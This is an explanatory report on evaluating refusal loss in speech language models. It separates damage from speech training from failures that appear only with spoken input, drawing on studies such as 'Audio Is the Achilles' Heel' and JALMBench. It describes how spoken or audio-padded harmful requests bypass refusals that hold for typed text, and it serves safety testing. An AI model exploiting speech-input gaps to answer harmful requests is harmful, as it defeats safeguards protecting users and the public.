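# Separating Adaptation Damage from Speech-Input Effects in Safety Tests of Speech Language Models

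## How speech is added to a language model

A speech language model is a language model that accepts spoken input. Developers build many of them by connecting a speech-processing network to the input of a finished chat model and training the combination to answer spoken questions. The chat model has usually already learned to refuse harmful requests, but after the conversion it often refuses fewer of them. Either the new training damaged its ability to refuse, or it still refuses harmful requests when they are typed but not when they are spoken. These faults need different repairs, so a safety test has to distinguish between them.

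In this report, the original model is the text model before conversion, the adapted model is the result of the conversion, and the backbone is the text model's network inside the adapted model. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) calls adapted models that reply in text "speech-aware text LMs". It treats models that learn from speech alone, or from speech and text together, separately.

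An older way to talk to a text model is through a cascade, in which a speech recogniser turns speech into a written transcript and passes it to the text model. The text model never receives any sound, so nothing in it has to change. But the transcript leaves out the speaker's tone of voice, any transcription errors are passed on to the text model, and the user has to wait for one system to finish before the next can start. Arora and colleagues give these drawbacks as the main reasons for building models that take audio directly.

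### One request, spoken and typed

Suppose someone says, "Tell me how to break into my neighbour's house," which takes about four seconds. Phi-4-Multimodal, which Microsoft built on its text model Phi-4-Mini, is a convenient example of how a model processes this speech because Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) gives the size of each part of the model.

The microphone produces a waveform, which is a list of air-pressure readings. At the common rate of 16,000 readings a second, four seconds of speech come to 64,000 numbers. Signal-processing software condenses these into 400 sets of 80 numbers, one set for every hundredth of a second. Each set describes how much energy the sound has at different pitches.

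The speech encoder comes next. It is a neural network that turns sound into vectors (lists of numbers) containing what the speaker said and some information about how they said it. Microsoft took its encoder from an existing speech recogniser. This encoder shortens the sequence eightfold, so it outputs the request as 50 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

The backbone cannot use the encoder's vectors directly because it works with vectors of 3,072 numbers, whose meanings it learned from text. A small network called the projector (many papers call it an "adapter") converts each encoder vector into one with the right size and, if training has gone well, roughly the right meaning. In Phi-4-Multimodal, the projector has two layers.

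The 50 converted vectors then enter the backbone where the words of a typed message would go. Ultravox, an openly available speech model from Fixie.ai, works this way. According to the *Model Card for Ultravox*, the text prompt contains a placeholder for the audio, which the software replaces with the vectors made from the recording. The backbone passes the whole prompt through its layers and writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This process doesn't require a written transcript of the request.

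A refusal is usually clear from its first few words. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) examined 300 refusals by the speech model Qwen2.5-Omni, and all of them began with "I'm".

If the user types the same sentence, software called a tokeniser splits it into about ten tokens, and a lookup table supplies a stored vector of 3,072 numbers for each. The backbone has always used this table, and the vectors enter it directly, without an encoder or projector. The spoken request instead reaches the backbone as 50 vectors from the projector, which was trained to make them resemble those from the table.

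*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that feed continuous vectors to the backbone, as Phi-4-Multimodal does, from models that first convert speech into units from a fixed set. Developers can add those units to the backbone's vocabulary like extra words. In both designs, typed text reaches the backbone by a separate, shorter path.

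Testers usually turn written collections of harmful requests into synthetic speech with text-to-speech (TTS) software, and rarely ask people to read the requests aloud. Yang, Ho and Lee (2025), in *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models*, describe this as the usual practice in safety studies of these models. It is also useful because every request then exists in a typed and a spoken version with the same words.

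### Where the refusals come from

After a language model is first trained to predict the next token in large amounts of text, it has no particular habit of refusing requests. Developers add one by training the model on example conversations, some of which show a harmful request followed by a polite refusal. They usually then have people or other models compare two replies to the same request, and train the model to make the preferred kind of reply more probable. For Phi-4-Mini, Microsoft used preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness together with its own collections. An independent team also attacked the model repeatedly, and the developers wrote new training data to cover the weaknesses it found. All of this training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and produces no list of banned topics that a later developer could copy or check. Foo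 and Lee found that refusals of spoken requests in five adapted models depended mostly on the middle and later layers of the backbone, and hardly at all on the features they tested where the audio enters it. This is consistent with the order of training, since the backbone learned to refuse from text before anyone attached the speech parts.

### What the speech training may change

Adaptation needs speech paired with the output the model should produce. Much of this data is ordinary, such as recordings with transcripts, speech with translations, and everyday questions read aloud by text-to-speech software. Microsoft used about two million hours of transcribed speech in the first stage alone. Unless developers add safety examples, little of this data trains the model to refuse. Whether that matters depends on which weights the training can change.

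The most cautious choice is to train the projector and freeze the backbone, which means leaving its weights unchanged. A typed prompt then passes through exactly the same weights as in the original model. *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (2026) describes a popular recipe that trains only the projector. The Ultravox developers also train the encoder, but they keep the backbone frozen.

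A middle option is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds a correction *BA*, so the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. *B* is a tall, narrow matrix and *A* is a short, wide one, and training adjusts only these two. The narrow dimension, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. Phi-4-Multimodal uses a rank of 320, so for a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix, which has about 9.4 million weights, the correction needs about 2 million. Because the correction stays separate, software can switch it off when no audio is present, which is why Microsoft says its model's performance on pure text does not change. This no longer holds if developers merge the correction into *W* or leave it on for every input, because typed prompts then pass through an altered backbone too.

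The third option is to train the whole backbone, which gives the model the most freedom to learn speech but also the greatest risk of losing existing abilities. *Symbiotic Architecture for Post-Hoc Audio Extension of Frozen Language Models* (2026) reports severe losses on text tasks after this kind of training, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. However, those tasks measured general ability, which can decline without the model getting worse at refusing harmful requests.

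### Two explanations for a missing refusal

Suppose the adapted model hears the request about the neighbour's house and explains how to do it. On the first explanation, the weights that used to produce the refusal have changed. This can happen even if nobody trained the model on anything harmful. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) reports that three speech models, after further training on harmless audio with their encoders frozen, still detected harmful content but refused it less. Those models already accepted speech before the experiment, so the result shows that such damage can happen but not how much of it the original conversion causes.

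In the second explanation, the model still refuses harmful typed requests, but a problem in how the backbone receives or handles audio prevents it from refusing spoken ones. The audio may be misrecognized. If "break into" reaches the backbone as something closer to "bake in two", there is no harmful request left to refuse. Alternatively, the model may receive the words well enough to repeat them correctly but still answer the request. Refusal training used only the vectors of typed tokens, and the projector's vectors can carry the same words yet differ enough from typed ones that they don't trigger the learned refusal. Yang and colleagues note in their survey that speech models often accept spoken requests that they refuse when typed, as this explanation predicts.

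Both faults can occur in one model. They can also overlap, because speech training might change the backbone's weights in a way that shows up only when the input is audio. In that case, the model's refusals of typed requests look normal despite the change.

### Why the repair depends on the cause

If the backbone has lost its refusals, the remedy is to protect it during adaptation or restore it afterwards. Developers can freeze it, confine the changes to a LoRA correction that they switch off for text, or include the old text training data in the new training. *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling* (2026) instead adds new layers for speech, which can be removed to recover the original model.

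None of this helps much if the backbone was never damaged. In that case, the model needs safety training on speech or a better link from audio to text. Microsoft converted its text safety data to speech with TTS and trained Phi-4-Multimodal on it. In Microsoft's own tests, the model gave harmful content in 3.25% of replies to spoken prompts and 4% of replies to typed ones. Aloufi and colleagues, using different prompts and a different judge, found the same model less safe on audio than on text, so the safety training may not help much beyond the kind of request Microsoft tested.

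The second kind of remedy is a better link. Developers can train the adapted model to answer spoken questions the way the original model answers the same questions when they are typed. *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained the adapted model to match the original's answers on spoken questions, to close the gap between speech and text, and on typed questions, to undo forgetting. Using both together raised Qwen2.5-Omni's overall score from 75.08 to 77.19 on spoken input and from 78.60 to 79.86 on typed input. The experiment is a weak test of whether this training repairs refusals, because the model's safety score was already 99.80 out of 100 beforehand.

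The same paper's measurements also show that freezing the backbone does not fix a poor link between the speech input and the language model. Freeze-Omni, a speech model with a frozen backbone, scored 30.98 on spoken multiple-choice questions, while its original model scored 82.86 on the typed versions. Its refusals still held up, with a safety score of 97.30 on spoken requests. A model can therefore follow speech badly and still refuse, so testers cannot infer how well its refusals work from a general measure of speech ability.

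A tester also cannot identify the cause from responses to spoken requests alone. Wang and colleagues gave LLaMA-Omni, a speech model built on Meta's Llama 3.1, the spoken version of AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. It scored 11.35 out of 100 for safety. Foo and Lee likewise found that it refused almost nothing, and left it out of their analysis. Either a damaged backbone or an intact one with a bad speech link would produce a score like that. The score on the same requests in writing distinguishes the two cases. LLaMA-Omni scored 98.46 on these, slightly above the original model's 96.54, so there was almost no loss of typed refusals to repair.

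## Three measurements that split the loss

The LLaMA-Omni example used three scores: the original model on typed requests, the adapted model on the same typed requests, and the adapted model on the same requests spoken. A tester can use these to split the total loss of safety into the part already present with typed requests and the part that appears only with spoken ones.

The usual measure is the harmful-answer rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Many papers call it the attack success rate. Let *a* be the original model's rate on typed requests, *b* the adapted model's rate on the same typed requests, and *c* the adapted model's rate on the spoken versions. Then:

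- adaptation loss = *b* − *a*
- speech-input loss = *c* − *b*
- total loss = *c* − *a* = (*b* − *a*) + (*c* − *b*)

The two parts always add up to the total because *b* cancels. Only the model changes between *a* and *b*, and only the form of the input changes between *b* and *c*. Everything else must stay the same, including the wording around the request, the number of attempts and the judge that decides which answers are harmful. If the typed and spoken prompts come with different instructions, the speech-input loss will include the effect of those instructions.

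Errors in *b* are easy to miss because they don't change the total loss. If *b* is five percentage points too high, the adaptation loss comes out five points too large and the speech-input loss five points too small. Models with a frozen backbone can be used to check for such errors, because their *a* and *b* should differ only by chance.

### The missing fourth measurement

Two models and two kinds of prompt make four combinations, but a tester can measure only three of them.

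| | Typed prompt | Spoken prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | *a* | cannot take audio |
| Adapted model | *b* | *c* |

The original model has no encoder or projector for sound, and a cascade built on it is only a stand-in for the missing measurement.

If the fourth rate existed, the tester could compare how much adaptation changed the handling of spoken requests with how much it changed the handling of typed ones. Without it, the tester knows the effect of adaptation only for typed prompts and the effect of speech only for the adapted model. The split therefore cannot identify a change to the backbone's weights that affects replies only when the input is audio, and it counts any harm from such a change as speech-input loss. This could realistically happen, since Roh and colleagues attribute their audio models' lost refusals to weight changes in the backbone's late layers.

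### An early example

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) made all three measurements in *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, on speech models that are now old. (This is a different team from Yang, Ho and Lee, who wrote the survey.) They took 350 harmful questions on seven topics, including fraud, malware and illegal drugs, from FigStep, a set first used to attack models that accept images. They produced the spoken versions with Google's text-to-speech software.

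Each model answered every question five times, with some randomness in the choice of each token. Llama Guard 3, a text classifier, labeled the answers safe or unsafe. The team ran the whole experiment three times and averaged the results.

The results include two harmful-answer rates. The rate by attempt is the share of a run's 1,750 answers that were harmful. The rate by question is the share of the 350 questions that got at least one harmful answer in five attempts, and it is usually much higher. The figures below are by question unless noted otherwise.

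In the spoken condition, the model received the question as audio with a typed instruction: "Please generate detailed steps for the question in the audio." To compare typed and spoken questions under the same instruction, the team wrote a wrapped prompt, which gave the typed question as "the audio content" and ended with that instruction, although no audio was attached. A third prompt was the typed question alone.

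The speech models Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio are the clearest example. Yang and colleagues compared both with the text model Qwen-7B-Chat, though it may not be the right original for one or both of them. The results with the wrapped prompt were as follows.

| | Original, typed | Adapted, typed | Adapted, spoken | Adaptation loss | Speech-input loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 21.81% | 44.00% | 77.24% | 22.19 | 33.24 | 55.43 |
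| Qwen2-Audio | 21.81% | 28.48% | 56.67% | 6.67 | 28.19 | 34.86 |

The losses are in percentage points. Both models became more likely to answer harmful written questions, and more likely still to answer spoken ones. For Qwen2-Audio, about four-fifths of the total loss appeared only with speech.

The paper's best-known number is an average safety drop of 45.15% for these two models relative to their backbone. This is the average of their total losses, 55.43 and 34.86 points, because the backbone received the questions as text while the two models received them as speech. The figure therefore includes more than damage to typed refusals. Adaptation accounted for an average of 14.43 points, about a third of the drop, and switching the input to speech accounted for the other 30.72.

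These results should not be assumed to hold for current models. In *VoxSafeBench* (2026), every open model and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of harmful requests that came without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals). Switching from text to audio did not substantially reduce refusals.

### The wording changes the answer

The wrapped prompt asks for detailed steps, which encourages a model to comply. It raised the original model's harmful-answer rate from 8.10% for the plain typed question to 21.81%. On the plain question, the adapted models scored 19.71% (Qwen-Audio) and 20.95% (Qwen2-Audio), so their adaptation losses were 11.61 and 12.85 points. Qwen-Audio's loss was roughly half what it was with the wrapped prompt, and Qwen2-Audio's was nearly double. Adaptation seems to have damaged Qwen-Audio more than three times as much as Qwen2-Audio when measured with the wrapped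 prompt, but slightly less when measured with the plain question.

For Qwen2-Audio, it is also possible to work out the speech-input loss without the instruction, because the model accepts audio with no accompanying text. Yang and colleagues report in an appendix that it then gave a harmful answer to 25.43% of the questions. This allows a second complete split for the same model and the same 350 questions:

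| Wording for Qwen2-Audio | Adaptation loss | Speech-input loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapped, asking for detailed steps | 6.67 | 28.19 | 34.86 |
| Question alone | 12.85 | 4.48 | 17.33 |

Most of the loss comes from speech when the instruction is included, but about three-quarters comes from adaptation when it is left out. The instruction added 7.53 points to the adapted model's rate on typed questions and 31.24 points on spoken ones. Perhaps the model gives more weight to the typed instruction, which looks harmless by itself, when the harmful part of the request arrives as sound. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

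A developer who saw only the first row would work on the link between audio and text, while one who saw only the second would try to restore the backbone's refusals. Both wordings are reasonable, since the plain question is closer to how someone talks to a voice assistant and the wrapped prompt is closer to an app that sends a recording with instructions attached. But a tester must use the same wording for typed and spoken questions. Subtracting Qwen-Audio's plain typed rate from its rate on spoken questions with the instruction would give a speech-input loss of 57.53 points, 24.29 of which would be due to the instruction.

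### Checking the scale

Percentage points can also mislead, since a rate must lie between 0% and 100%. Rises from 2% to 4% and from 50% to 52% both count as two points, but the first doubles the number of harmful answers and the second increases it only slightly. The split might therefore depend on where the three rates lie on the scale.

One way to check is with log-odds. If *p* is the harmful-answer rate as a fraction, the odds of a harmful answer are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds are zero at a rate of 50%, negative below it and positive above it. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The two losses still add up exactly to the total loss, because the middle value cancels as before.

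For Qwen-Audio with the wrapped prompt, the three rates become −1.28, −0.24 and 1.22. The adaptation loss is 1.04 and the speech-input loss is 1.46, so adaptation accounts for 41% of the total, compared with 40% when the losses are measured in percentage points. For Qwen2-Audio, the rates become −1.28, −0.92 and 0.27, which gives losses of 0.36 and 1.19. Adaptation accounts for 23% of that total, compared with 19% when measured in percentage points.

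The choice of scale matters somewhat more when the rates are low. With the question alone, adaptation's share of Qwen2-Audio's loss is 74% in percentage points and 81% in log-odds. When results are counted by attempt, the three rates are only 2.17%, 6.59% and 10.06%, and the share is 56% in percentage points and 72% in log-odds. Adaptation accounts for most of the loss on either scale, so the choice of scale changes the conclusion much less than the wording of the prompt does.

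### When a loss is negative

Yang and colleagues also tested two sizes of SALMONN, a speech model built on the text model Vicuna. The same subtraction gives some strange results with the wrapped prompt.

| | Original, typed | Adapted, typed | Adapted, spoken | Adaptation loss | Speech-input loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN-7B | 80.86% | 63.90% | 67.33% | −16.96 | 3.43 | −13.53 |
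| SALMONN-13B | 76.38% | 70.29% | 75.33% | −6.09 | 5.04 | −1.05 |

Yang and colleagues attribute SALMONN's negative adaptation loss to irrelevant replies, not to speech training making the model safer. Vicuna had little safety training and answered most of the harmful questions, so SALMONN could score lower just by replying off topic. As evidence, they cite the opening words of replies to spoken questions. When Qwen2-Audio avoided a harmful answer, it mostly began with a refusal such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". SALMONN-7B began its safe and harmful replies with much the same words, such as "To" and "Sure", which suggests it was trying to answer in both cases.

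A deflection is a reply that neither refuses nor answers, and deflections can hide a drop in refusals if a tester measures only the harmful-answer rate. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 harmful requests and answers the other 80. After adaptation, it refuses 5, answers 65 and gives irrelevant replies to 30. Its harmful-answer rate has fallen by 15 points, even though it refuses only a quarter as many requests as before. A tester needs to count refusals separately to detect that drop.

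*SALMONN* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a likely source of the irrelevant replies. The team trained only a connecting network and a LoRA correction to Vicuna, together about 33 million weights, or 0.24% of the 13-billion-parameter version. Much of the training consisted of transcribing speech and describing sounds. Partway through, the model sometimes ignored its instructions and responded as if asked to do one of these tasks. The team called this "task over-fitting" and added a short final stage of training on twelve stories to reduce it. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that some of the problem remained, although Yang and colleagues did not test whether it caused the irrelevant replies.

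The larger SALMONN gave fewer irrelevant replies because it was more capable, according to the conference version of the study by Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025). This would explain why it had higher harmful-answer rates than the smaller model, since a more capable model can look less safe because it stays on the subject.

The adaptation loss also depends on whether harmful answers are counted by question or by attempt. On plain typed questions, SALMONN-13B's loss is −3.33 points by question but +17.60 points by attempt. Vicuna-13B gave at least one harmful answer to 48.76% of the questions, but only 21.26% of all its answers were harmful, an average of about two in five attempts on each of those questions. SALMONN-13B gave at least one harmful answer to slightly fewer questions, 45.43%, but averaged more than four in five attempts on each. The rate by question does not reflect this increase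 because it counts a question with one harmful answer the same as a question with five.

Irrelevant replies may also affect the Qwen-Audio figures. Yang and colleagues found that the opening words of Qwen-Audio's replies followed the same pattern as SALMONN's, so some of its harmless replies to spoken questions were probably irrelevant rather than refusals. If so, 77.24% understates how often it failed to refuse.

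Newer models can have the same problem. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight speech models on harmful and stereotyped requests in five languages. A judge decided separately whether each reply was safe and whether it was related to the request. GPT-realtime-2 was the safest model overall, but 9.9% of its replies were "safe by accident", the paper's term for a harmless reply to a misunderstood request.

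### What happens inside the models

Yang and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, to see whether harmful and harmless questions remained distinguishable when the input was speech. GPT-4-turbo wrote a harmless counterpart for every harmful question, for instance by changing a question about how to manufacture illegal drugs into one about how to prevent it. For each question, the team recorded the vector from the last layer at the last position of the prompt, just before the model starts its reply.

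They then plotted these vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep nearby points close together. In Qwen-Audio, harmful and harmless questions formed more distinct groups when typed but were mixed when spoken. In Qwen2-Audio, typed and spoken questions formed one large cluster. Within it, a clear boundary separated harmful from harmless typed questions, and a much narrower one separated harmful from harmless spoken questions. In both sizes of SALMONN, harmful and harmless questions were mixed in every condition, as they were in the original Vicuna models.

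The maps fit the harmful-answer rates well, since Qwen2-Audio, the model with the clearer boundary for spoken questions, also answered fewer of them harmfully. But the vector at the end of the prompt largely determines the first word of the reply, so a model about to refuse will usually have a different vector from one about to answer. The maps may therefore only show the loss of refusals again, without showing what caused it. T-SNE also distorts distances, so the width of a gap on the map is a poor measure of how well the model separates the two kinds of question.

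In another experiment, the team typed the plain harmful question and attached audio with no speech in it, either silence or random noise lasting 2 to 14 seconds. This changed Qwen-Audio's harmful-answer rate by up to 32.58 points, which must have been an increase because the rate without audio was only 19.71%. Mishearing could not have caused the change, since the model had the whole question in writing.

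Part of the apparent speech-input loss may therefore come from the presence of any audio at all. Subtracting the 32.58 points from Qwen-Audio's speech-input loss of 33.24 would be wrong, because one figure comes from the plain question and the other from the wrapped one. To separate these effects, a tester could add a fourth condition with the typed question, the same instruction and a silent recording.

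### The same split for general ability

Adapted models also get worse at ordinary tasks, and researchers have divided that decline in a similar way. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (Cuervo, Seto and colleagues, 2025) compares the original model on text with the adapted model on speech, which corresponds to the total loss. It attributes the gap to two faults: forgetting, which is a change in how the model handles text, and cross-modal misalignment, which is a difference between how it handles text and equivalent speech.

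They measure both with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If *A*(*w*) and *B*(*w*) are two models' probabilities for the token *w*, then

KL(*A* ‖ *B*) = Σ *A*(*w*) ln(*A*(*w*) / *B*(*w*)),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The result is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Tokens that *A* considers likely count the most.

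Let *Q* be the original model and *P* the adapted one. Forgetting is

*F* = Σ KL(*Q*(next token | typed text) ‖ *P*(next token | typed text)).

The vertical bar inside the brackets means "given". The formula compares the two models' predictions for the next token on the same typed text, and the outer sum adds the results over a broad sample of text. As in the adaptation loss, only the model differs between the two sides.

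Misalignment is

*M* = Σ KL(*P*(next token | typed text) ‖ *P*(next token | same content with speech)).

Both sides use the adapted model. It receives text on the left and the same content with some passages as audio on the right. Only the input differs, as in the speech-input loss.

In a simplified example, a reply to a harmful request can start only with "I'm", which leads to a refusal, or "Sure", which leads to an answer. The original model gives "I'm" a probability of 90%. The adapted model gives it 60% when the request is typed and 20% when it is spoken. For this prediction, forgetting is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The same calculation, applied to the adapted model's typed and spoken probabilities, gives a misalignment of about 0.38.

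The direct divergence between the original model on text and the adapted model on speech is about 1.15, much more than the sum of the two parts, 0.61. Unlike differences between rates, KL divergences for successive steps do not generally add up to the direct divergence. A tester can therefore use *F* and *M* to measure two faults, but cannot present them as shares of a total.

To see how the faults affect performance, Cuervo and colleagues trained many speech versions of Qwen2.5-3B, varying the objective, the data and the amount of training. They tested each version on typed and spoken forms of six multiple-choice benchmarks. They ran their regressions on the versions trained on existing speech recordings, which cover fewer subjects than the text used to train language models.

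Misalignment, on a logarithmic scale, predicted the scores on spoken questions with an *R*² of 0.75, and forgetting predicted the scores on typed questions with an *R*² of 0.74. Both values come from leaving out one model at a time and predicting its score from the others. A value of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean predictions no better than guessing the average.

The two faults tend to occur together, so misalignment also partly predicts typed scores, and forgetting partly predicts spoken scores. Cuervo and colleagues therefore checked what each measure adds once the other is known. Misalignment explained 56% of the remaining variation in spoken scores, while forgetting explained 5%. For typed scores, forgetting explained 32% and misalignment explained none. One would expect this pattern if the two measures capture different faults.

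This result is still a correlation among about 30 versions of one small model. When the analysis included both the amount of training and misalignment, the amount of training predicted spoken scores better. The benchmarks also contained no harmful requests, so the result supports the general idea of two separate faults but can't be used to estimate how either affects refusals.

The same paper gives accuracies for several published models, so their losses can be split using the ordinary three measurements. In this table, a positive loss is a fall in average accuracy, in percentage points.

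| | Loss on typed input | Further loss on spoken input | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 2.2 | 15.6 | 17.8 |
| DiVA | 3.0 | 23.1 | 26.1 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 13.6 | 6.5 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.3 | 1.7 | 5.0 |

GLM-4-Voice and Qwen2-Audio have similar total losses, but most of GLM-4-Voice's loss was already present on typed questions, while most of Qwen2-Audio's appeared only with speech. A test that compared only the original model on text with the adapted model on speech would not have shown this difference.

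There is some uncertainty about what the developers of published models started from and how they trained them. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, avoided this uncertainty by building eight speech models from four known text models. They trained the whole backbone in four of the speech models and a LoRA correction in the other four. On average, performance fell by 25%, of which 8.79 points came from the training and 16.46 from the switch to speech.

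Their overall score includes AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests that Wang and colleagues used, and they report its refusal rates separately. These rates show that the speech-input loss can shrink a great deal during training. After 2,000 training steps, the LoRA version of Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.50% of the typed requests and 11.15% of the spoken ones. After 10,000 steps, it refused 97.69% of the typed requests and 79.66% of the spoken ones. Typed refusals hardly changed while spoken refusals rose sharply, so testing the model early would have shown a far larger speech-input loss.

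Xiang and colleagues do not list the original models' refusal rates on typed AdvBench requests, so the exact adaptation loss can't be calculated. Seven of the eight models still refused at least 97.69% of typed requests after training, so each lost at most 2.31 points. The LoRA version of Qwen2.5-1.5B refused only 88.08%. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97.31% when it received transcripts from a speech recogniser, so the LoRA version probably lost around nine points in adaptation. The version with a fully trained backbone refused 99.04%, even though full training changes far more of the model.

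## Typed prompts: comparing the adapted model with its original

Xiang and colleagues built their own speech models, but a tester who downloads a finished one first has to find its original, the checkpoint (a saved set of weights) from which speech training began. A later version from the same family may refuse more or fewer requests than that checkpoint, and *b* − *a* would then include that difference in the measured effect of adaptation.

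### Which model did Qwen2-Audio start from?

Researchers have named three different originals for Qwen2-Audio. Yang and colleagues used Qwen-7B-Chat, which Alibaba had trained for conversation and which refused most harmful questions. Lu, Kuan and Lee (2025), in *Speech-IFEval*, name Qwen-7B, the same model before chat training. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, used Qwen2-7B, from the next generation. Papers that only build on or test Qwen2-Audio also differ. *It Hears, It Sees too* (2025) names Qwen2-7B, and *ChildVox* (2026) names Qwen-7B.

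Alibaba's own reports suggest that Qwen2-Audio was adapted from Qwen-7B. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) states that the model "still incorporates" Qwen-7B. "Still" refers to the earlier Qwen-Audio, which started from Qwen-7B's pretrained weights, as described in *Qwen-Audio* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2023).

The network's dimensions are consistent with this. Qwen-7B has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, while Qwen2-7B has 28 layers and uses vectors of 3,584. The activations Billa examined in Qwen2-Audio came from layers numbered 0 to 31 and had about 4,096 numbers each, which matches Qwen-7B.

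The confusion may come from the model type "qwen2", which appears in a configuration file for Qwen2-Audio that *MultiMed-ST* (2025) reproduces. The software uses that entry to choose which code to run, and the entry does not indicate where the weights came from.

The choice of backbone matters because, in Billa's work, pairing a speech model with the wrong one lowered its measured agreement with a text system by up to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Switching to Qwen2-7B barely changed the agreement for Qwen2-Audio, which would make sense if Qwen2-7B was also the wrong backbone.

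If the documentation doesn't make clear which model is the original and the weights are public, a tester can compare each candidate's weights with those of the adapted backbone. Further training usually moves each weight only a little, so the original should be much closer to the adapted backbone than an unrelated model of the same shape is. If the developers froze the backbone, its weights should be identical to the original's.

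### An original that never learned to refuse

If Qwen2-Audio started from Qwen-7B, adaptation could not have removed many refusals because, according to Lu and colleagues, Qwen-7B had not been trained to follow instructions. They report that the Qwen audio models learned this during speech training. Chu and colleagues describe training Qwen2-Audio first on many audio tasks, then on example conversations, and finally on pairs of answers that people had marked as good or bad. Its refusals probably come mostly from the last two stages.

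This changes the meaning of the adaptation losses that Yang and colleagues' figures give for the two Qwen models. They concluded that training on audio had diluted the safety of the backbone. But Qwen-7B-Chat is another descendant of Qwen-7B, and Qwen2-Audio didn't pass through it. If *a*<sub>base</sub> is the harmful-answer rate of Qwen-7B and *a*<sub>chat</sub> that of Qwen-7B-Chat, then

*b* − *a*<sub>chat</sub> = (*b* − *a*<sub>base</sub>) − (*a*<sub>chat</sub> − *a*<sub>base</sub>).

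The first bracket is the effect of speech training on Qwen-7B, and the second is the effect of chat training on the same model. Their difference shows that Alibaba's speech training produced weaker refusals than its chat training did. This matters to someone choosing between the two models, but it isn't damage, and it needs a different fix. Freezing Qwen-7B during speech training would only have preserved a model that had never learned to refuse, so the developers would have had to start from the chat model or add more refusal training.

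Qwen-7B is the correct original to compare against, but the result is hard to interpret. A model trained only to predict text may respond to a harmful question by writing more questions. Its harmful-answer rate could then be low even if it never refuses, and speech training could raise the rate just by teaching the model to answer questions.

Lu and colleagues avoided the problem by not reporting a forgetting figure for either Qwen audio model. Qwen2-Audio followed 47.11% of their instructions, compared with 73.34% for Qwen-7B-Chat and 83.11% for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the chat version of Qwen2-7B. It would appear to have lost 36% of its instruction-following ability compared with the first and 43% compared with the second, although neither is the model it was adapted from.

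The speech-input loss, *c* − *b*, doesn't involve the original model, so Yang and colleagues' results for Qwen2-Audio on spoken questions support the same estimate of that loss whichever original is right.

### Matching the typed conditions

Once testers have the right original, they need to give both models the same prompt under the same conditions. Chat software adds markers to each message to show who is speaking and where the turn ends, in a layout called the chat template. The original learned to refuse within one template, but speech training may have used another. If so, a tester can run both models with the original's template, then run the adapted model again with its own. A large gap between the adapted model's two results means that the template accounts for some of the apparent loss.

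*Factorized Delayed Streams Modeling for LLM-based Streaming ASR* (2026) gives an extreme example of a format problem. It measured how well text models still predicted ordinary text after they were trained to recognise speech. On one text collection, two of the adapted models assigned 51.77% and 77.97% of their probability to special tokens used only for speech recognition. This left less probability for real words, so the models appeared to have lost more of their language ability than they had.

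The paper corrected for this by rescaling the probabilities of the text tokens to add up to 100%. For example, if the special tokens take 78% and the right word gets 11%, the word's rescaled probability is 11/22, or 50%. After this correction, the differences between the adapted models shrank substantially, but all of them still predicted text much worse than the original. The format explained part of the decline, and forgetting probably explained much of the rest. The paper didn't test refusals, but the first word of a refusal could lose probability in the same way.

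The system prompt, text a developer places before the conversation, can matter even more. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve speech models on plain harmful requests. When the requests were spoken, the models gave harmful answers 21.5% of the time on average without a protective system prompt, and 9.2% to 11.9% of the time with one of three prompts that told them to reject harmful requests. Ordinary system prompts probably have smaller effects, but some software inserts one by default. A tester should therefore print the complete text that reaches each model and compare the two texts.

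Any wording around the request must also be the same for both models, because changing it changed Qwen2-Audio's typed results in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Even an instruction that only specifies the answer's format can affect performance. When Lu and colleagues added one, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy at recognising a speaker's emotion fell from 67.5% to 39.5%.

The decoding method, which chooses each token of the reply, can hide a loss completely. In the earlier example, the reply starts with either "I'm" or "Sure", and the original model gives "I'm" a probability of 90% while the adapted model gives it 60%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so both models refuse and the measured adaptation loss is zero.

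If the software instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the harmful-answer rates are 10% and 40%, a loss of 30 points. Yang and colleagues tried each question five times and counted it as harmful if any attempt produced a harmful answer. Counted that way, the rates become 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, a loss of 51 points. All three results describe the same two models, so testers should report the decoding method and use the same one for both.

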